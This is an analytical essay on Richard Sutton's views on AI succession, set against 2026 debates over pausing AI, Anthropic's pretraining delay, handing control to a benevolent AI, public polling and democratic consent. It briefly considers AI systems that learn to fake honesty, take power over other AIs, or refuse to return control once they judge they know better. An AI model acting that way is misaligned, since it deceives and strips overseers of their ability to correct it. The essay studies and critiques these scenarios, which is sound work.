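In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, with the missile treaties in mind. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic thought all the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe this was a genuine call to slow down.

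Inspectors would have one advantage with AI because training the most capable models takes large data centres that are hard to hide. Sutton's own research could remove that advantage. Jin asked him about his long-term goal of running a trillion-parameter model that learns continually on about 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current hardware but might be possible in five to ten years. If they succeed, monitoring data centres would reveal much less, and Sutton's claim that nobody can control the spread of AI would become truer. This possibility is a reason to try to reach agreements soon.

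In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is weak evidence that anybody can coordinate a slowdown, since it did not include one. But it does show that the leaders of much of the American industry are few enough to meet together, which makes Sutton's 2015 claim that there are "too many independent actors" less obviously true of the most advanced systems.

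### A six-week delay

Companies can also slow down on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September. The delay ran from November to January, and Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

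The passage appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), where one reader asked whether the delay was real. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of training. Another reader thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake pause.

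The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures buy. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, it compared the six-week delay with "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a new frontier model to help develop the next one:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
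| A 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

A 42-day delay thus postpones dangerous capabilities by perhaps 5% to 7% of that time. This is probably mainly because research continues during the delay, so the company can train a better model when it starts. Lifland thinks these estimates slightly understate the effect, and all the medians come from wide ranges. The figures for waiting periods also assume that companies apply the waits the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

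These numbers support Sutton's doubts about one company's ability to change when dangerous capabilities arrive. They are much weaker evidence about whether the delay was worthwhile, because Anthropic wanted the time for work on alignment and security. If six weeks of that work makes a model noticeably safer, the delay achieves its purpose even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days.

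In response to an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei agreed with Sutton that stopping AI is infeasible, and added that it is undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he thought that the size of the risk depends on people's choices, and he proposed laws to control the pace. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal.

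Sutton may be right that such a deal is impossible. He could also argue that any deal would eventually fail. If the chance of failure is p each year, the chance that the deal lasts n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 2%, it has an even chance of lasting 34 years, and with p at 0.5%, 138 years. Unless p keeps falling, the deal will almost certainly fail at some point. But a few decades would be a long time to work on alignment, the law and the terms on which people live with AIs. Even if succession will happen eventually, that is no reason to think those decades would be wasted.

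### Racing ahead or permanent dictatorship

Amodei and Lifland defend positions that Byrnes accused Sutton of overlooking. Months before the interview, Byrnes wrote that Sutton seemed to offer a choice between a race to superintelligence, at the risk of human extinction, and a permanent global dictatorship, which he called "an outrageously false dichotomy". Byrnes's own preferred option is a superintelligence that wants to treat people well. He acknowledged that a technical plan for this would not be enough, since companies could ignore it, carry it out badly or cut corners to beat their competitors.

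As Byrnes read him, Sutton described human extinction as a likely part of the future he hoped for, but denied that he was arguing for it. Byrnes thought the supposed choice might explain this apparent contradiction. Someone who believed there were only two options could consistently say both, by treating extinction as a bad outcome worth risking to avoid a permanent dictatorship. Byrnes therefore thought it inaccurate to call Sutton "omnicidal".

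The charge seems somewhat too harsh, because Sutton told Patel in the interview that succession could have good, less good and bad outcomes, and that people should try to make the future good. He is also right that a permanent ban would need a very powerful institution to enforce it. But the four steps don't show that a temporary limit would need one, and he gave Patel no reason to prefer the fastest route to superintelligence over a slower, more careful one.

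Sutton argued that wanting to control the future is a mistake. He said that people should avoid feeling entitled to a good future because "we are here first", and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must develop the way one wants. He thought people have more control over their own lives and families and should work on those. This is sensible advice for most people, but it applies less well to somebody building a superintelligence, who is doing more to decide everyone's future than a person who asks them to wait.

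### The age of design

Being inevitable wouldn't make succession good. Sutton told Patel that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments. He also said that how people feel about change depends on how good they think the present is, and that he thought it was "pretty bad". Both points are reasonable, but at most they show that some changes would be improvements. Patel replied with the example of someone in Russia in the early 1900s who could see that the tsar was governing badly and that the country needed change. Such a person would still want to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

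Sutton argues separately for taking pride in succession, based on the history of the universe. He divides this history into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He calls plants, animals and people replicators because they can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work, as parents do when they have a child. Engineers understand what they design, so they can change it in more ways and at different speeds. In what he calls the age of design, people design AIs, which go on to design other AIs. According to the Shanghai government, he said in his Shanghai talk that people should embrace this "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure".

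The new minds might not be designed in this sense. Sutton has long wanted people to build in general principles and let the system learn everything else. *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026), a Chinese report on a talk Sutton gave in July 2026, describes a proposed architecture called OaK in which the agent even sets its own subproblems. The builders of such an agent would understand how it learns, but they might have little idea of what it had come to believe or want.

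The contrast with replication is weak too. Sutton told Patel that future AIs "may not be replicated at all", but by 2026 he expected people to copy capable agents. A civilisation that grew by copying agents would be full of replicators, though it could also redesign them.

Whether designers should be proud depends on what they have designed. In his slides, Sutton compared AI to the splitting of the atom, which he noted led to both atomic power and atomic bombs. A physicist can be proud of understanding fission without being proud of every use of it. Working out how intelligence works would also be a great achievement, and people could be proud of it even if they decided not to build a successor. The order of the four stages also doesn't show that the latest is the best. A star is not better than the dust it formed from, except perhaps because stars made life possible, which is a reason only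 if life is worth having.

Sutton thought people could choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as alien and be horrified. Patel answered that people could still have reason to worry about AIs they saw as kin. The Nazis were human, but anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them.

If people come to understand their successors as well as Sutton hopes, they will be more responsible for them. Parents can't do much about the temperament a child is born with, so nobody blames them for it. A designer who understood how a mind works and could have made it kinder would not have that excuse. The age of design therefore gives people a stronger reason to choose their successors' values, which the non-control principle discourages.

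### Raising AIs like children

Patel took up the comparison with offspring and said it might be wrong for parents to have very specific plans for their children, such as making a son president and a daughter the head of Intel. But he thought it right to give them good, robust values, so that they behave reasonably if they become powerful. He suggested a similar attitude to AI, saying its values should be "robust and steerable and prosocial".

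Sutton questioned the word "prosocial" and asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel didn't think so, but he pointed out that parents still manage to give their children a good education. He replaced "prosocial" with "high integrity", such as being honest and refusing to take part in something that seems harmful. Sutton then restated the idea as teaching children general principles that make good developments more likely. He added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called very important, and concluded, "That's all good." He said children would still come up with values that seem strange to their parents.

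Patel's answer is good. People can teach a child not to lie without a complete theory of morality, and if they taught nothing until everyone agreed, the child would learn from whoever was around.

By agreeing, Sutton accepts some influence over a successor's goals. Someone has to choose the general principles and train the AI to follow them, and honesty and a refusal to do harm rule out many goals. This is very different from letting an AI's values develop without guidance. It is closer to Yudkowsky's position than one might expect, since he also wanted the future to inherit human values without requiring humans to stay in charge. They still disagree about how much people need to specify and how hard that is.

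Sutton and Patel agreed without discussing Patel's word "steerable," the one most relevant to control. A parent can steer a small child, but a grown child with integrity will refuse some of what the parent asks. Sutton did not say whether an AI should go through a similar period of obedience, how it would end, or what people should do if they discovered too late that the lessons had failed.

Sutton's non-profit research institute, Openmind, is working with a company in Beijing on a "robot kindergarten", with machines tough enough to learn by trial and error for months without breaking. In 2026 he told Jin that the idea is to treat robots as individuals with the potential to grow, help them mature, and guide them to join human society and serve it. Joining society fits his earlier picture of AIs as citizens, but serving it is harder to reconcile with his objections to slavery. He may only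 mean service in the sense that a teacher serves the community.

The comparison works only if the pupil can learn to care about what it is taught. Byrnes thinks most humans can because they have inborn social drives. He gives the example of psychologists who tried to teach empathy to sociopaths and apparently taught them to fake it better. A reinforcement learning agent without similar drives might learn to pass every test of honesty without caring about honesty. Parents also have many years in which their child is weaker than they are, and a child who turns out badly can't make a thousand copies of itself. Teaching AIs can still be useful, but the builders would have to design an AI that can learn such lessons, as well as decide what to teach it.

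Sutton's condition that change be voluntary could protect people, depending on what it means. On a weak reading, nobody may force a person to have a brain implant or use an AI. People who refused would still have to live in a world run by AIs, much as someone who refuses to drive still has to live in a city built for cars. On a strong reading, AIs may not take the leading power from humans unless humans agree. The protection would then depend heavily on who has to agree, and whether one country or a minority could refuse for everyone.

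The strong reading conflicts with the four-step argument. If succession will happen whatever people decide, they cannot refuse it, and asking for their agreement would be a formality. Sutton could reply that succession will come about through many small voluntary choices. But people can freely make each of those choices and still reach a result that most of them would have rejected, as with the companies that replace their managers with AI.

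## 2026: who may hand over control, and with whose consent?

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, but he did not say whose agreement would count. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay on "Cheerful Apocalyptics", people in technology who expect AI to replace humans and don't mind, and it counted Sutton among them. Over the next year the dispute spread to the heads of the largest AI companies, and writers began to distinguish two positions. Successionists think that AI should inherit the world. Supporters of handover want humans to give a trustworthy AI the final say over humanity's future, for humanity's benefit. Sutton shares something with both groups but fits neither well.

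### The successionists

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium that Daniel Faggella held in New York in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said humans carry it now, like a torch, but AI might carry it much further and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine. If so, he suggested, people should let AI take it further, and should not tie their moral hopes to the human species forever.

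The argument depends on the AI being conscious, and an AI could be intelligent without being conscious. It also doesn't show that humans have to disappear, because they could create successors and continue to live alongside them. Humans and AIs might compete for resources, as Shiller expected, but the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI civilisation that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving this planet to humans.

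Some guests went further than Faggella. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a library also preserves human text, and the survival of a people's books doesn't mean that the people survived. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and then let AI direct the evolution of both, and he expected only a select group to survive.

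Samuel objected that value is always value to someone, not value from some cosmic viewpoint, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to anyone who treats people as mere carriers of something precious, but a weaker one to the claim that AIs would have valuable lives too, since those lives would be valuable to the AIs.

Samuel says that successionism is not a fringe view, and mentions that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, since one of the speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Sutton agrees with the successionists that it is wrong to suppress more intelligent minds. Unlike the biologist, he wants change to be voluntary, and unlike people who welcome extinction, he expects humans to have a comfortable retirement.

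### Handover to a benevolent AI

The essayist Scott Alexander distinguished successionists from supporters of handover in his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover". According to Michael Parekh's summary in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, successionists want AI to rule even against human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, which Alexander finds plausible.

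In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) takes Alexander to favour a version he calls "God". People would build a godlike AI, convince themselves that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. If the AI really were fully aligned, this would be hard to object to, because it would give people as much freedom as was good for them. But people could be wrong about its alignment, and Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent.

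How sure they should be depends on what they expect otherwise. Let a handover to a good AI be worth 1 and a handover to a bad one 0. Let continued human rule be worth h if it avoids catastrophe, and let r be the chance that it doesn't, in which case it is also worth 0. If p is the probability that the AI is good, handing over is better than never doing so when:

p > (1 − r) × h

Suppose that h is 0.8. Someone who sees no danger in continued human rule should then be more than 80% sure of the AI. If r is 0.3, 56% is enough, and if r is 0.5, 40% is enough. People who are frightened of the alternative will therefore accept a much less trustworthy AI. That is reasonable for each of them, but much of the danger comes from the race to build superintelligence, so the companies in the race are also lowering the standard that their own products have to meet. (The comparison also leaves out the option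 of waiting to learn more, which Christiano recommended.)

A man building AI at one of the large laboratories gave Teslo almost exactly this reasoning. He did not prefer rule by an AI, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo replies that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would consent to it.

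Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the handover view, as does a higher share of people in core jobs inside them. The figure appears to come from her conversations in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks, not from a survey. It includes both people who welcome a benevolent AI ruler and people who are resigned to one. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats it as the share who "support" handover, which suggests that they all welcome it. The man at the laboratory is only resigned to handover, and would probably vote for something else if he thought he could.

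In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that most AI companies know people don't want a handover, but that the companies have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that humans keep control by using AIs to monitor other AIs and by keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz thinks this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and says Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. If Mowshowitz is right, people who reject both handover and a halt have not yet explained what they want instead.

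### Amodei's denial

Mills (2026) brought this argument to a wider public on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Her sources said that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he had described one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

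Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wanted AI to stay under democratic authority and thought no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up self-determination. According to *Anthropic CEO Calls Claim About AI Taking Over Human Will Absurd* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the news site Phoenix, he said that the case against autocracy applies in full to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting an AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

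The distinction is useful, but many decisions fall on both sides of it. A judge who always follows an AI's recommendation on bail has both automated a task and changed who decides whether people are jailed before trial. Distributing a society's resources is a large part of what governments do, so the economy in Amodei's 2024 essay is closer to government by AI than a self-driving car is. However, he presented that economy as only one possibility and said that the AIs' choices could derive from human values.

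The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. On 5 December, Williams wrote that one could reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh's newsletter mentions one such leader, co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Mowshowitz, however, thinks the denial matches everything else he knows Amodei to have said in public.

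Mowshowitz seems closer to the truth about Amodei's stated view, because most of the remarks on Mills's list concern particular kinds of decision. Williams may still be right about other people at the company. But a company could bring about a handover that its chief executive sincerely opposes, by automating one task after another until nobody could take the work back. Amodei made a similar point about his competitors, who he said talk about human control while selling products that automate as much as his do. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta had said that people should not accept one.

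Anthropic is open to the same criticism. It said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Amodei's answer is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their own successors. The company considers it unsafe to let Claude build the next frontier model without meaningful human supervision and understanding.

### Who would decide, and who could undo it

Anthropic had already asked Claude to put safety first when its aims conflict, in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. That reason would weaken if people found a reliable way to check a model's values, so the rule does not commit anyone to permanent human control.

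The positions differ mainly in who sets the goals of the most powerful AIs and who could change course later:

| Position | Who sets the AIs' goals? | Who can reverse the decision? | What would justify the transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton: many agents and no ruler | The agents, starting from what their builders gave them | Nobody, since he thinks succession is inevitable | He mostly predicts the transfer, and calls it something to be proud of |
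| Faggella: a worthy successor | The successor | Nobody, if humans have died out | The successor would carry consciousness and value further than humans can |
| Handover to one benevolent AI | The AI, once people are satisfied that it is aligned | Nobody, unless the AI allows it | The AI would look after human interests better than humans do |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic, through training | Anthropic and other legitimate overseers, during the present phase | Nothing yet, though better evidence about AIs' values might justify more independence later |
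| Lasting human control | People, ideally through democratic institutions | People | Nothing |

Sutton's objection to central control applies to the third row at least as strongly as to a government that controls AI. He wanted a world with no dominant forces, and a single AI that arranged the world as it saw fit would be the most dominant force in history. Sutton also asked Patel whether there are any universal values everyone can agree on. If there are none, a godlike AI would have to prefer some people's values to others', just as a human ruler does.

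Supporters of handover could reply that a good ruler would tolerate disagreement and let people live in different ways. A ruler might do so, but people would then be free only as long as the ruler allowed it. Sutton and Amodei disagree about much else, but both reject that arrangement. Amodei wants democratic institutions to keep authority over AIs, whereas Sutton wants AIs to be independent participants and would probably see permanent authority over them as another form of dominance.

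A stronger reply is that Sutton's world might turn into a handover anyway. Mowshowitz thinks most of the alternatives people suggest are unstable. In the last of Sutton's four steps, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power over time. If one AI or group of AIs stays ahead of the rest, the same process could leave it in charge of the other AIs too. People would then have a single ruler without having checked whether it was benevolent, which is worse than what Alexander proposes. Sutton needs to explain why power would stay divided, and the coral reef example doesn't do that.

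Sutton seems to have added no new argument about control in 2026. His interviews about Oak Lab were mostly about how agents should learn, and his remarks on robot education and on machines as future persons fit what he had said before. But founding a company changes his role in the dispute. If Oak Lab succeeds, he and his colleagues will have to choose the first rewards of agents that keep learning for years, and decide whether anyone can switch those agents off. They will then be making the kind of decision for other people that he has said nobody should feel entitled to make.

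### Being well looked after and being in control

A benevolent AI might give people nearly everything they want. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a definition that helps explain what they would still lack. To be in control, in their sense, is to be able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They list four things that this takes:

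- People must be able to set goals, and to change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the groups and systems they rely on must fit together well enough with their own.

None of this requires people to control AI. A farmer doesn't control the weather but can still decide to grow wheat and usually get a harvest. Chin and colleagues point out that writers often equate losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to shape the world, and they provide a framework in which humanity might lose that control but keep that ability. This helps Sutton somewhat, because if AIs kept to their own affairs, people could set and reach their own goals without owning or commanding any AI.

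The definition counts against rule by a godlike AI, however kind. Suppose the AI cures diseases, ends poverty and prevents wars, and would have done so whatever people decided. People would get what they wanted, but they would not have brought it about and could not choose something else. A nursing home patient who gets every meal he likes is in a similar position if the staff decide where he lives, whom he sees and when he goes out.

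Chin and colleagues also describe how the ability to set goals can fail. A group may cease to exist, or its members may be unable to choose together. It may keep some goals but lose the ability to set them in one area, or become unable to change goals that no longer suit it. Humanity as a whole already has trouble choosing together, which is what Sutton meant when he said that people never had control. But control in this sense comes in degrees and exists at different levels. A town can decide to build a school, and a country can ban a dangerous drug, although no one speaks for the species. A permanent handover would end humanity's power to change course at the highest level, and probably at many lower ones.

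People can also lose control without AI gaining it. If AI disrupts the food supply or makes news impossible to check, people may become unable to reach their goals or work out what they want. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way, so avoiding a formal handover is not enough to keep people in control.

### Public opinion

Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a poll by Blue Rose Research on the futures that AI companies describe as success. The firm asked slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults:

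| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| See an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

With a random sample of that size, chance would usually shift a result by about two percentage points, so even the 59% is a clear majority. Teslo takes the results as a rejection of AI "gone right", which may go slightly too far. If people are asked to imagine a superintelligent AI that governs well but don't believe in such an AI, they will probably answer about the kind they expect.

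Other polls from 2026 had similar results. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This is compatible with the 58% who would push the stop button, since people who prefer slowing down may still choose to stop if the only alternative is to carry on.

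Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Many people therefore seem to want humans to control AI but distrust the particular humans who would control it. Sutton shares that distrust, but the public favors a remedy closer to independent regulation than to independent AIs.

These surveys carry much more weight on who should govern humans than on whether AIs have rights. If an AI is a person, a majority against AI rights doesn't show that it has none, because majorities have often opposed rights for people who deserved them. Who governs humans is largely for humans to decide, but an American poll represents only about 4% of them.

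### People who object, and people not yet born

Most people accept that democratic decisions bind those who voted against them. The losers can win the next election, they keep certain rights whatever the majority wants, and they can usually move away. A permanent handover to one AI would remove the next election, make everyone's rights depend on the AI, and leave people nowhere else to go. A simple majority therefore seems too weak a basis for it. Many countries already require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions, even though later generations can amend them again. In the United States, three quarters of the states have to agree.

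No company or government could meet that standard at present. In the Blue Rose poll, at most 41% of Americans supported living under a superintelligent AI, even counting everyone who did not reject the idea. An AI company's shareholders can't supply the missing consent, and neither can its customers, because subscribing to a chatbot is not a vote on who should rule.

Requiring unanimous consent would protect objectors completely, but it would also let one person block something everyone else badly wanted. A more practical solution is to let people choose between separate communities, some governed by AIs and others by humans. This form of succession fits Sutton's principles best, because it is voluntary, involves many agents and has no overall ruler. Sceptics could also see how the experiment went. But the AI-run communities might soon become much more powerful than their neighbours, who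 would then depend on the AIs' restraint whether or not they had agreed to it.

People who don't exist yet can't consent to a handover. At about 130 million births a year, it would take a little over sixty years for the people born after a handover to outnumber those who were alive when it happened. A vote by everyone on Earth today would then represent only a minority of the people affected, and that share would keep shrinking.

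Present generations can't avoid making decisions for later ones, and refusing a benevolent AI could also harm later generations if the AI would have prevented a war or a plague. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so parents should avoid closing off choices their children will want to make for themselves as adults. Applied to whole generations, this principle would allow people to use AI very widely but not to give it powers their grandchildren could never take back.

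An AI that ran the schools and the news would greatly influence what the grandchildren thought, even if it never lied to them. They might be happy with the arrangement, but Robo-Jeeves is happy too, and Schwitzgebel and Garza did not think that this made his position acceptable. The grandchildren's contentment would be better evidence if they knew of other ways to live and could choose them.

The AI's own consent may matter too. If the ruling AI is a person, and its makers trained it to want only humanity's good, Bales's objection to willing servants would apply to it even though it holds power.

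### Can a step that nobody can undo be voluntary?

An irreversible choice, such as donating a kidney or having a child, can be entirely voluntary if the person understood what it involved and could have refused. Permanently handing over control to AI is harder to justify on both counts. Nobody knows what life under a superintelligence would be like after a hundred years, and there is no earlier case to learn from. And people who believe that the alternative is extinction, as the man Teslo spoke to did, are not choosing freely in the usual sense. Their agreement counts for even less if the company asking for it is also helping to create the danger.

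A more basic problem is that handing over control would end people's power to make such choices. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and such a contract gives up that freedom for good. People under a benevolent AI would not be slaves, and they might have every comfort and never have to work. But Mill's objection is to permanently losing the power to choose, however well people are treated afterwards. Sutton thinks it wrong to keep AIs in permanent subjection, so he has reason to be wary of asking humans to accept it.

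A reversible handover would avoid much of this objection. People could let an AI run one service, such as a country's electricity grid, for ten years, and then vote on whether to renew the arrangement. But by then there may be no engineers left who can run the grid by hand, which would make the right to take back control worth little. A government could pay some engineers to stay in practice and have them run the grid without the AI for a week each year, much as pilots train for autopilot failures. This would cost money, and companies or countries that skipped it would have an advantage.

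Regular drills would also show whether the AI gives control back when asked, but not whether it would still do so in the tenth year if it had decided by then that it knew better.
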